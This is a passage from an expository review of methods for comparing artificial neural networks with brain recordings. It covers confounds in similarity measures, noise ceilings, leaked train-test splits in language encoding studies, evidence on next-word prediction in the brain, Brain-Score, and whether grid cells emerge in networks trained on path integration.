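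The second network learned to rely only on the pixel. It classified perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance when it was missing. Yet on photographs with the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks. When the pixel positions were unrelated to the dissimilarities, the score was much lower.

The team then repeated the experiment with brain recordings. They took images that other researchers had shown to macaques and added a small patch to each, positioning the patches to mirror the dissimilarities in the monkeys' IT recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched IT as well as a network trained normally on natural images.

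Dujmović and colleagues used the brain's own dissimilarities to place the patches, which no natural confound could do. They addressed much of this objection in their last experiment, where they placed pixels using only the category hierarchy, with animate things far from inanimate ones and faces closer to bodies than to objects. The pixel-reading network now matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did. Natural confounds such as colour and texture plausibly follow the same hierarchy, since a dog resembles a cat more than a ship in most respects.

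The experiments show that two systems can have a high RSA score while using completely different features. As Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, they do not show that existing scores arose this way. Finding the responsible confound in natural photographs would be hard, and better statistics help only partly. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* offers tests whose conclusions generalise to new subjects and new stimuli, but a model that relies on the background still passes them if every new animal also stands on grass.

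Sometimes the confound is also part of the brain's response. Responding to a claim that networks predict IT mainly by processing backgrounds, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that IT itself encodes features unrelated to an object's category. A network that captures such a feature matches IT in that respect, but this isn't evidence that it recognises objects the way IT does.

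### The same function with different representations

The opposite error is also possible. If someone triples unit A's activity in the two-unit network and divides its outgoing weights by three, the output stays the same for every input, but RSA between the old and new hidden layers is 0.87 and CKA is 0.78.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in linear networks, whose units add up their inputs without applying any further function. A network with one hidden layer computes $W_2W_1x$ from an input $x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

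$$W_2W_1x = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

so one can transform the hidden layer by $Q$ and undo the change on the way out. The team derived equations for all the weight settings that solve a given task equally well. In one such solution, the hidden responses to a set of items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. The dissociation runs the other way too, since changing only $W_2$ changes the function and leaves the hidden layer as it was.

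They then let networks drift at random among solutions that performed equally well. For many of these solutions, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. Regression scores depended mainly on the type of solution, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

In networks that keep their hidden activations and outgoing weights as small as possible, however, the task and training data completely determine the similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues found that the need to resist noise in the weights pushes a system towards such solutions, while the need to be accurate on new data or to resist noise in the inputs does not. Synapses fluctuate, so brains may well be under this pressure, and penalties on large weights push artificial networks in a similar direction. If so, a shared representation reflects a shared need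 for robustness as well as a shared task.

Similar problems occur in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues reshaped the hidden layer of a digit-reading network into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its answers on the training set. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks computing the same complex function can look less similar to each other under RSA than either does to a network computing only simple features. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that symmetries in the stimuli can give equally good codes different similarity matrices.

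Internal organisation may differ even when the function and the scores agree. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained digit-reading networks with and without an extra pressure that made hidden units specialise in single digits. Accuracy was about 98.5% either way. Specialised networks scored 0.961 on RSA and 0.976 on CKA when compared with ordinary ones, and ordinary networks scored 0.958 and 0.976 when compared with each other. However, a measure of how the units' response profiles cluster fell from 0.958 to 0.502, and the specialised networks performed worse on blurred images. This difference may not matter for a claim about representation, but it would make a claim about parts and their connections wrong.

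Yamins and Nayebi argue that hard tasks remove most of this freedom. Their proof relies on the fixed function that each unit applies to its summed input. A common one, the ReLU, sets negative sums to zero, so a unit's response has a bend at zero. Mixing one network's units before this step moves the bends, so the next layers of the two networks no longer match linearly. Two networks that match linearly before and after this step must therefore match unit by unit, at least for the units that the task requires. In a second theorem, they derive matches in earlier layers from a match at the output. They conclude that the choice of score matters little for hard tasks.

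The theorems hold for *minimal* networks, which have no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi concede that when systems do have duplicate units, raw RSA and CKA can mislead even on hard tasks, because their scores depend on how many copies of a unit each system has. We don't know whether brains are minimal. Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen 5% of the neurons recorded from mouse retina and visual cortex gave almost the same scores as the whole sample. That looks like redundancy, though neurons that are redundant for a few laboratory stimuli may be indispensable in other situations. In language models, the unit-by-unit result also fails for the residual stream, the list of numbers in which Claude's "France" pattern lies.

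### The noise ceiling

A score of 0.6 might be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how noisy the recordings are. Neurons respond somewhat differently each time the same photograph appears, and no model can predict that variation from the photograph. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any model could reach given this variation.

To estimate it, researchers split the repeated trials into halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages. Suppose that the correlation at one electrode is 0.5. The average of all trials is more reliable than either half, and the standard Spearman–Brown formula puts its reliability at

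$$\frac{2 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} = 0.67$$

A perfect model would correlate with that average at $\sqrt{0.67} = 0.82$. A network that correlates at 0.6 therefore reaches $0.6/0.82 = 0.73$ of the maximum possible correlation and accounts for about 54% of the explainable variance.

Dividing by the noise ceiling corrects only for variation between repeats. The green background is the same on every trial, so any response it causes counts as explainable, and a model that relies on the background gets full credit for predicting that response.

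### One brain as the standard for another

Even a noiseless recording of one monkey would not perfectly predict another monkey's brain. A network that falls short of the noise ceiling may still resemble a monkey's brain as closely as a second monkey's brain does. Researchers therefore also need to compare animals with each other, correcting for noise in both. For RSA between animals A and B, Feather and colleagues use

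$$\frac{\mathrm{RSA}(A_1,B_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{RSA}(A_1,A_2)\;\mathrm{RSA}(B_1,B_2)}}$$

where the subscripts mark the two halves of the trials. If two monkeys score 0.42 with each other and each scores 0.6 with itself, the corrected similarity is 0.70. A network with a corrected score of 0.63 then looks far from perfect, but it has reached 90% of what a second monkey achieves.

Feather and colleagues proposed a standard based on this comparison, the *NeuroAI Turing Test*. It requires a model of a whole organism to match both behaviour and internal activity, and it can also assess a model of a single brain area. The researcher chooses a measure and uses it to calculate the distances between each pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test fails to distinguish the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

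Feather and colleagues report that models match activity in mouse visual cortex, and macaque IT responses to object images, about 90% as well as one animal's activity matches another's. Models fall clearly short in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex and in human hearing and language. Feather and colleagues infer that models have little room left to improve on the standard object-recognition data, and that the field needs harder tests more than small gains on old ones.

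The test is easy to pass when there are few animals. Three monkeys give three distances between animals and, for one model, three distances to the model. Even if the model's three are the largest of the six, an exact two-sided rank test gives $p = 0.10$, which is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Passing then depends entirely on the second condition. Feather and colleagues accept that poor data can make the test too lenient, and treat this as a reason to collect more data. They also place similarity of internal activity at Marr's algorithmic level. The pixel readers and the drifting linear networks suggest that this is one level too ambitious when activity is the only evidence.

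### How the permitted mapping changes the verdict

Each similarity measure allows some mappings between two systems and forbids others, so whether the systems match can depend on the measure used. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different measures pick out different mechanisms, and that nothing settles which one matters for recognising objects. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose to settle this by measurement. They identify the *inter-animal transform class*, the strictest set of functions that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, and allow only those functions when comparing a model with a brain. This puts into practice the second requirement of 3M++.

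They first tried the idea on artificial "animals", copies of one image network trained from different random starting weights. Linear regression between the same layers of two copies worked only moderately well because of the function that each unit applies to its summed input. The copies were close to linearly related before that step, less so after it, and close again at the next layer. So they built a mapping that undoes the function, applies a linear map and then reapplies the function. This mapping predicted much better than plain regression, and a far more flexible seven-layer network did not do substantially better.

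A good mapping should also distinguish between different layers or brain areas. Thobani and colleagues checked whether responses from the same layer or area looked more alike across individuals than responses from different ones. The strictest method, which matches individual units to each other, failed to identify the same area in two individuals. The seven-layer network made different layers look too similar.

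The results from real brains were broadly similar. In recordings from 31 mice across six brain areas, an approximate version of the new mapping predicted best and unit matching predicted worst. In human fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs, however, simple penalized regression predicted about as well as any other method. Thobani and colleagues suggest that voxels are too coarse to show the effect of single neurons' response functions.

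Their most practical finding is that the direction of prediction matters. A model that could pass for another member of the species should be predictable from a brain, as well as predicting the brain. They compared ordinary vision networks with *topographic* ones, whose training also constrains how units are laid out in space, roughly as neurons are on the cortex. All the networks predicted the human brain about equally well, but the brain predicted topographic networks with a moderate spatial constraint much better than it predicted the others. The ordinary networks apparently contained much that the brain data could not account for, which could not be detected by regression from network to brain alone.

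Some of that unexplained content may be in the brain, in neurons that the recording missed or whose signals were averaged away within a voxel. Thobani and colleagues leave open how sampling few neurons affects this reverse direction. Their specificity check tests whether a mapping can distinguish one visual area from another. A harder test would be whether it can distinguish a network that recognises objects by shape from one of Dujmović's pixel-reading networks when both score equally well against the same area.

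## Ruling out other explanations of a high score

Dujmović and colleagues built their pixel-reading networks to show that the measure could give misleadingly high scores. In research on language, one of the most cited studies in the field unintentionally produced a similar result.

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested 43 language models against three sets of brain recordings. In one set, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In another, five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read 52 unconnected sentences word by word. In the third, five people listened to stories in a scanner. The best model overall, GPT2-XL, reached close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories.

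Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that were better at guessing the next word of a text also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44, while skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, made no difference. They took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. They also found that GPT2-XL reached about 51% of the ceiling before any training, and inferred that the model's architecture contributes a lot to the match.

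A score near 100% can still leave most of the variance in the recordings unexplained, because the ceiling was low. For the passages, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, so even a perfect model would explain only about a tenth of the variance. In data this noisy, a weak nuisance signal can make up much of what any model predicts.

### Test data that leaked

An encoding model must be tested on responses that were not used to fit it. Schrimpf and colleagues picked their test sentences at random, so the regression might be fitted to responses to sentences 1, 2 and 4 of a passage and tested on the response to sentence 3. Brain signals change slowly, fMRI signals especially, so neighbouring responses resemble each other for reasons that may have nothing to do with the words. If a voxel's signal was high throughout one passage because the reader happened to be alert, a regression that can identify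 which passage sentence 3 came from will correctly predict a high value.

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a model that contains information about which sentences were neighbours, but none about what they mean. They gave each sentence its own column, then blurred the values across the columns within each passage. Sentence 3, for example, might have the values 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in the four columns for its own passage, and zero in the columns for every other passage.

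With randomly chosen test sentences, this model predicted the brain about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. To find out whether the two were predicting the *same* variance, the team fitted them separately and together and calculated

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{network}}}$$

where each $R^2$ is the share of variance explained in the test data. If the network alone explains 4%, the simple model 3% and the two together 4.5%, then the network adds 1.5 points, and the simple model accounts for $1 - 1.5/4 = 62.5\%$ of what the network explains. The neighbour model accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's success on the passages, over 50% on the sentences and nearly all of it on the stories.

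Researchers can fix this by holding out whole passages, sentences or stories, which they call *contiguous* splits. The neighbour model then scores zero by construction. GPT2-XL's scores also fell, but stayed significantly above zero.

Random splits inflated some scores more than others, which changed the comparisons between models. On the passages, GPT2-XL's early and late layers did best under random splits, while its middle layers did best under contiguous splits. The two layer profiles were strongly *anti*-correlated, at between −0.60 and −0.86. The link between better next-word prediction and better brain prediction also disappeared among models that take context into account. When Hadidi and colleagues retested 36 of the original models, they found a significant correlation only if they included static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence.

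The way Schrimpf and colleagues represented each sentence also favoured GPT-style models, which read from left to right, over models that use the words on both sides. Each scan in the passage data covers a whole sentence, so a researcher has to reduce the network's lists of numbers, one per token, to a single list. They used the list for the last token, which is always the full stop. With that method, left-to-right models did significantly better in 51.1% of the comparisons, even with contiguous splits. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed over all the tokens instead, the figure fell below 10%.

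Some of the variance that the neighbour model captures probably comes from language, because sentences in one passage also share a topic. The neighbour model's success therefore does not mean that GPT2-XL predicted only drift, but random splits cannot separate the effects of drift and language.

### What an untrained network picks up

If random weights give half the achievable score, something other than learning must produce that half. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the architecture was responsible. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues traced the effect in the passage data to two simpler properties, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage.

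Sentence length affects the representations of a model with random weights because of the function that each unit applies to its summed input. The sums average zero, but the function shrinks negative values more than positive ones, so the outputs average slightly above zero. Adding up the outputs for all the words in a sentence therefore gives a larger total for a longer sentence. Position affects the representations because GPT2-XL adds a particular vector to each token according to its place in the text. Even when those vectors are random, sentences at the same point in different passages have similar representations.

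A regression on length and position alone accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained network explained in one of the two passage experiments and 100% in the other. Adding the untrained network did not significantly improve the prediction of any voxel after the team corrected for testing many voxels.

*Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of drawing the starting weights of an untrained GPT-2. The model scored well above chance with the defaults of a popular software library, but about zero when all weights were drawn from one narrow bell curve. Both versions have the same architecture, so architecture alone cannot explain the higher score.

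An untrained network is a useful control because it shows how much of a score a researcher can get without any learning. But it is a poor control on its own, because even with random weights, its responses reflect simple properties of the stimuli. The researcher also has to test those properties directly.

### Adding features one at a time

Feghhi and colleagues also did this for the trained GPT2-XL. They started with length and position, then added in turn static vectors for the content words, vectors that distinguish a word's senses (a computer mouse from the animal), and a representation of sentence structure. The table gives the percentage of GPT2-XL's explained variance that each set of features accounts for in the two passage experiments.

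| Features in the simple model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| … and static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| … and word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| … and sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Language models are good at processing words in context, but a model that hardly does this can still get most of the score. For the sentences presented separately, a word's position in the sentence alone accounted for 81.6% of the score.

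That last figure is hard to interpret, because the original report on those recordings found that activity at many electrodes climbs from word to word, apparently as the reader puts together the meaning of the sentence. If so, word position tracks part of language processing, and subtracting its effect removes some of what the researchers wanted to study. Hadidi and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effect of position from that of building meaning. Their simple models had another advantage, because a regression on thousands of network units overfits more easily than one on a handful of features when the data are few and noisy. So a strong simple baseline shows that a dataset cannot support the claim about the network, but the claim could still be true.

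### How much of the field is affected

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who uses encoding models, reviewed an earlier draft of the re-analysis. In *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) called it "unequivocally correct" about the splits but feared that readers would reject a whole research programme along with one paper. He checked several studies from other laboratories and found that they had used contiguous splits or separate test stories. He also thought the three datasets were odd. They are small, and two use short, rather artificial texts. The analysis also keeps only brain areas that respond strongly to all sentences, which may be the wrong places to look for differences between sentences.

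The published version incorporates much of this. Hadidi and colleagues now limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They found random splits in only one of 28 studies that used other recordings. They also describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. Nastase points to one study in which models that predicted words better also fit the brain better. It used fMRI with 100 people and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, with 95.

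The correlation Schrimpf and colleagues reported may therefore be real, even though their data do not show it. Whether it means that the brain predicts words is a separate question.

### Prediction or useful features

*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) used better data for this question. Five people each listened to about five hours of podcast stories in a scanner, and the researchers tested their regressions on stories they had not used to fit them. They compared 97 representations of the text, taken from language models, translation systems, grammar taggers and static word vectors. The correlation between how well a representation predicted the next word and how well it predicted brain activity was 0.85, even higher than in 2021.

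They then tried other explanations of the same kind. They measured how well a compressed version of each representation could predict the other 96, as an index of how generally useful its information was. This index correlated with brain fit at 0.86. They also measured how well each representation could predict one taken from inside an English-to-German translation system, and this correlated with brain fit at 0.78. The reasoning that takes next-word prediction as evidence that the brain predicts words would also imply that people listening to English stories prepare to translate them into German, but none of the five listeners spoke fluent German.

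Antonello and Huth propose that a representation rich in information about language will do well at all of these tasks, including predicting brain activity. Predicting the next word is one way to learn such a representation, apparently a very good one. They acknowledge that their data do not prove this account, because the three correlations are too similar to choose between. But that similarity is enough to undermine the inference that the brain predicts the next word.

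Antonello and Huth's second argument is weaker. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth fits the brain best, and adding the last layer to the ninth explained no further variance anywhere in the cortex. Antonello and Huth argue that if the brain held predictions of the next word, the last layer should have explained some additional variance. But prediction might have trained the language system without the brain storing its guesses in a form like GPT-2's output. Antonello and Huth consider that version too vague to test. They may be right, but it is close to what Schrimpf and colleagues had proposed, and the layer comparison does not count against it.

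Later work has mostly favoured the useful-features explanation. Singh, Antonello and colleagues had an AI system answer 35 plain-language questions about each moment of a story, and used only the answers to predict fMRI activity. According to Nastase's 2026 review of their study, the answers predicted activity about as well as a language model's much longer lists of numbers. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted activity across a wide network of brain areas in people listening to Mandarin, English or French. But the changes in score from layer to layer did not follow surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, or a measure of how far each layer compresses its information.

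Other results show that the match is more than an artefact. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations with fMRI appear only for models trained on human language and persist under a different similarity measure. Early maps of where models predict brain activity were nearly symmetrical, even though language depends mainly on the left hemisphere. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* links the appearance of a left-right difference to a model's formal linguistic competence, roughly its command of the rules of a language. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, found that models made to fit the brain badly did substantially worse on language tasks than otherwise similar models that fitted it well.

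We would expect all three results if models and brains represent many of the same distinctions in language, but also if a brain score measures how much a model has learned about language in general. The results therefore give little support to the stronger claim that models and brains share an algorithm.

### Brain activity before a word is heard

Recordings with finer timing seem to offer a more direct test of whether the brain predicts the next word. If it does, some trace of that word should appear in the recording before the speaker says it.

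Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for such a trace in nine epilepsy patients, who listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded from the surface of the brain. They aligned the recordings to the start of each word and used the word's static vector to predict activity at many moments before and after that point, with a separate regression for each moment. The fit peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before it began.

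In a separate experiment, 50 people guessed each of the podcast's 5,113 words from the ten words before it. They were right 28% of the time on average, and a word's predictability for them correlated at 0.79 with its predictability for GPT-2. So people can predict many words when asked. In the brain recordings, when GPT-2 guessed wrong, activity before the word fitted the guessed word, and activity afterwards fitted the word the patient heard. The effect also remained when the researchers removed the information that each vector shared with the one before it.

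The words in a story depend on each other. "Holmes" usually follows "Sherlock", for example, so a regression can learn to associate the vector for "Holmes" with brain activity half a second earlier. It can do this even if that activity is only the listener's response to "Sherlock" and the brain has predicted nothing.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They first reproduced the effect in MEG recordings, including the finding that it is stronger for predictable words. Then they replaced the brain recordings with data from things that cannot predict. In one analysis, they used each word's vector to predict the vectors of earlier words. In another, they used it to predict the sound of the story before the word began, measured as the loudness in eight frequency bands and the overall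 volume. Both supposed signs of prediction, the above-chance fit before the word and the advantage for predictable words, still appeared, except that in one of the three datasets, which had less natural speech, the sound showed only the first.

Earlier researchers' corrections did not solve the problem. Goldstein and colleagues had dropped repeated word pairs such as "Sherlock Holmes" and used random vectors that encode only a word's identity. When Schönmann and colleagues did the same, the random vectors could still predict the earlier sound. Removing the part of each vector that the previous word's vector could predict eliminated the dependencies between the vectors, but the effects persisted in the sound.

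When GPT-2 guesses a word wrongly, brain activity may fit the guess better than it fits the real word. This is not enough to show that the brain was predicting, because a brain still responding to the preceding words would produce the same result. GPT-2 computes its guess from those words, so the guess is bound to be more closely related to them than a surprising word is.

These findings don't rule out prediction in the brain. Many experiments have found that people read unexpected words more slowly and respond to them differently, although this too could reflect the effort of fitting an odd word into the sentence. If the brain activates a word early, the pattern of brain activity before the word should resemble the pattern after it. Researchers who tested this with MEG and surface electrodes found no stable overlap. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*,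 concludes that encoding models are correlational and need to be paired with causal experiments.

The same difficulty affects an influential fMRI result. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, analysed the brain activity of 304 people listening to stories. They found that a language model's activations fitted this activity better when information about upcoming words was added. Antonello and Huth accept this small improvement but point out that information about the future can help a regression for incidental reasons.

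### Layer order and timing

Goldstein and his colleagues have also claimed that the brain processes language in a sequence of steps, over a few hundred milliseconds, that resembles the sequence of a language model's layers from first to last. In *The temporal structure of language processing in the human brain* (2024), they ran the moment-by-moment regression separately for each layer. Deeper layers fitted later activity best, particularly in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe involved in language.

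Dependencies between words could also explain why deeper layers best fit the brain's activity at later moments. Early layers of GPT-2 mostly describe the current word, and later ones shift gradually towards the next. The brain responds to the next word later because the word comes later. A layer that contains more information about the next word could therefore have its best fit at a later moment, even if the brain performed no sequence of steps like the model's. Adjacent layers are also nearly copies of each other, so a correlation across 48 layers rests on far fewer than 48 independent observations. Repeating the analysis with the sound of the story in place of the brain recordings, as Schönmann and colleagues did for prediction, would test whether word dependencies explain the pattern. If the best-fitting moment still moves later with depth, the pattern comes from the text.

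The fMRI study of Mandarin, English and French found that the fit varied less with a layer's depth than earlier work had suggested. This is only indirect evidence against a shared hierarchy, because fMRI is too slow to follow steps within a few hundred milliseconds. The ordering in the electrode data is real, but as of 2026 it has at least two explanations.

### Brain-Score and the limits of a ranking

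Schrimpf and colleagues took their approach to language from vision, where it had a longer record of success. In 2018 Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced *Brain-Score*, a public ranking of image networks. The original version combined how well a network predicts recordings from V4 and IT in macaques with how closely its errors on individual images resemble people's. The idea was that the networks that function most like the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. In their 2021 paper, Schrimpf and colleagues still regarded the vision results as strong evidence that the brain recognises objects through something like a deep convolutional hierarchy, in which each layer applies the same small filters across the whole image.

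If high scores favoured a particular mechanism, networks built differently should score lower. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 vision models with human fMRI responses to photographs, matching models so that only one property differed at a time. Convolutional networks predicted brain responses almost as well as transformers, which let every part of an image exchange information with every other part. Networks with different training objectives also predicted them about equally well. The set of training images made the largest difference. The models' internal representations clearly differed from one another, and Conwell and colleagues suspected that the usual methods of linking models to brains are too flexible to detect these differences.

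Researchers can tell whether a high score is due to a model's architecture only by running several other architectures through the same analysis. If they test just one, they will naturally credit it for the score. In language, Hadidi and colleagues also found that left-to-right transformers, two-way transformers and recurrent networks all predicted brain activity about equally well once the training and test data were properly split.

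The argument also relied on a trend that Yamins and colleagues found in 2014, that networks which recognise objects better also predict IT better. In 2018, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues reported that the link with Brain-Score was weaker among networks that scored above about 70% on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the trend had since reversed. In three separate experiments, the most accurate recent networks predicted IT worse than less accurate ones did. Maps of which parts of an image drove the IT responses suggested that this happened because networks relied more on features that IT does not use as they became better at ImageNet.

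Not every dataset shows a reversal. Performance and fit were still positively correlated across the 594 vision models that Shen and colleagues compared with human fMRI. The two studies differ in species, type of recording and measure of the match, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. But Linsley and colleagues also broke the trade-off by training networks to attend to the parts of an image that people find important. Whether a more accurate network resembles the brain more closely can therefore depend on what it learns to look at. A correlation across one generation of networks does not show that recognising objects well *requires* the brain's solution, and it needs retesting as networks change.

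A stricter comparison can sometimes separate models that tie on the usual score. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) scored a wide range of vision models against fMRI recordings of people watching short videos, and on the standard measure the models again looked equivalent. It then compared the models on a second measure, based on how closely each visual area resembles the others. This profile of resemblances is very stable from one person to the next, so a model layer that really matches an area should have a similar profile. Even top-ranked models often failed this test.

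### A test with a known answer

Nobody can check whether the model that scores highest against a real brain is the right one. In *System identification of neural systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) therefore replaced neural recordings with activations from an artificial network whose architecture they knew. They scored a set of candidate networks against these activations with linear regression and CKA, and tested whether the scores identified the right architecture.

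When a model stood in for the brain, the scores often failed to identify its architecture. Success varied a good deal with factors unrelated to the architecture, such as which images the researchers used. The scores were also unreliable guides to broader features of design. The researchers had full access to the stand-in brain's units, which made the task much easier than it would be with recordings from a few hundred neurons or voxels that each average a million cells.

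Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a similar test on a far larger scale, using human judgements instead of brain recordings. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. Then they had each model generate artificial judgements, as noisy as people's, and tried to identify which model had produced them. The best-fitting model was not always the right one. This matters for brain scores because they fitted each model by linearly transforming its features, which allows the same kind of flexibility as an encoding model.

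Tests of this kind estimate the probability of a high score when the mechanisms differ, which was the hardest number to estimate in the Bayesian calculation. For example, a researcher who wants to claim that recurrent networks match a brain area better than feedforward ones can generate artificial recordings from a feedforward network, add realistic noise, keep only as many units as the electrodes would sample, and run the planned analysis. If the recurrent networks also score higher on these artificial recordings, their higher score on the real recordings is not evidence that the brain area is recurrent.

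## Checking whether the modeller built in the match: grid cells

The checks described so far start from a finished network, after a modeller has chosen its architecture, its task and the form of its output. The modeller may have revised these choices until something brain-like appeared. The longest dispute about this problem concerns grid cells.

### Grid cells and path integration

A grid cell is a neuron in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus, a structure critical for memory. As a rat explores a box, the cell fires whenever the rat reaches one of a set of regularly spaced points. The points form a lattice of equilateral triangles, usually called hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, fire at only one or a few seemingly random spots.

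*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of theories about grid cells. A theory has to explain more than the hexagonal firing pattern. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the cells in a module share one lattice, but their firing patterns are shifted relative to each other. Each animal has a handful of modules with different lattice spacings. Some cells fire on the lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction.

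Most researchers think that grid cells are used for *path integration*, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. For example, someone who walks three steps north and four steps east in the dark can work out that the starting point is five steps away. The shifted lattices suit this task. If one cell is active and the rat takes a step north, the cell whose lattice lies one step further north should fire next, and this holds at every point of the lattice. Mice with disrupted grid cells also do worse on tasks that need path integration.

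### The claim that grids emerge

To study this, modellers train recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, to report a simulated animal's position from its velocity. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, found that "surprisingly" some hidden units developed grid-like patterns, while others resembled the border cells and band-like cells that biologists have also recorded. In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, then offered a mathematical account of why the grid-like patterns form.

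In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues compared networks of this kind with recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex. The best networks explained nearly as much of the variance as recordings from other mice did. Together, the results looked like strong evidence of convergence, because the networks had apparently developed the brain's odd solution without being trained on brain data.

Cueva and Wei's lattices, however, were square. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, re-examined Banino's units and found that they scored no higher than smoothed random noise on the usual measure, the *grid score*. To calculate it, one rotates the autocorrelation of a unit's firing map and correlates each rotated copy with the original. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after turns of 60 and 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150, so the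 score is the gap between the correlations at these two sets of angles.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often a network that learns path integration also forms grid cells. They trained over 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the units' response function, the training method, the random starting weights and the *target* (the format in which the network had to report its position). A network passed the task if its error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit scored above a threshold.

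Most networks learned the task, but few formed anything like a grid. That proportion depends on which settings the sweep included, so it isn't a general probability of grids forming. This sweep favoured grids because the team concentrated on settings close to those that had produced them before. Knowing which choice determined whether grids formed is more informative than knowing the proportion.

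| Target for the output | Lattices? |
|---|---|
| Two coordinates, or a distance and an angle | No |
| Artificial place cells, each a simple bump of activity (Gaussian) | None beyond what noise gives |
| A bump minus a wider bump of the same height | No |
| A bump minus a wider bump, with tuned heights | Rarely |
| A bump minus a wider bump, each scaled to sum to one across the place cells ("difference of softmaxes") | Yes, for some widths and starting weights |

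The difference between the last three rows was easy to miss. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, several of the earlier papers described a target with bumps of equal height, but their code used the softmax version.

Even the successful networks lacked features of the real system. Almost all formed only one module, and the width of the target bump determined the spacing of its grid. When the team gave each artificial place cell several bumps of varying widths, the networks still tracked position accurately but the grids disappeared. Real place cells do vary in these ways, although the test was harsh, with widths from 6 centimetres to a metre in a box 2.2 metres across.

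### How the target selects the lattice

The mathematics that Sorscher and colleagues worked out explains most of the table. Let $g$ list one hidden unit's activity at every location in the box, and let $P$ hold the target activity of all $n$ place cells, with one column per cell. The unit should help to reconstruct $P$ while avoiding negative activity, so the problem is to minimise

$$\|P - gg^{T}P\|^2 + \sigma(g), \qquad g^{T}g = 1$$

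where $\sigma(g)$ is a penalty on negative values. Leaving the penalty aside, training changes $g$ roughly according to

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \Sigma g - \lambda g, \qquad \Sigma = \tfrac{1}{n}PP^{T}$$

Each entry of $\Sigma$ measures how similar the target activity is at two locations. The patterns that $\Sigma$ amplifies most outgrow the rest. If the place cells cover the floor evenly, these patterns are waves across the floor, and $\Sigma$ amplifies a wave of wavelength $2\pi/k$ by $|\hat p(k)|^2$, where $\hat p(k)$ is the amount of that wave in a single place cell's target.

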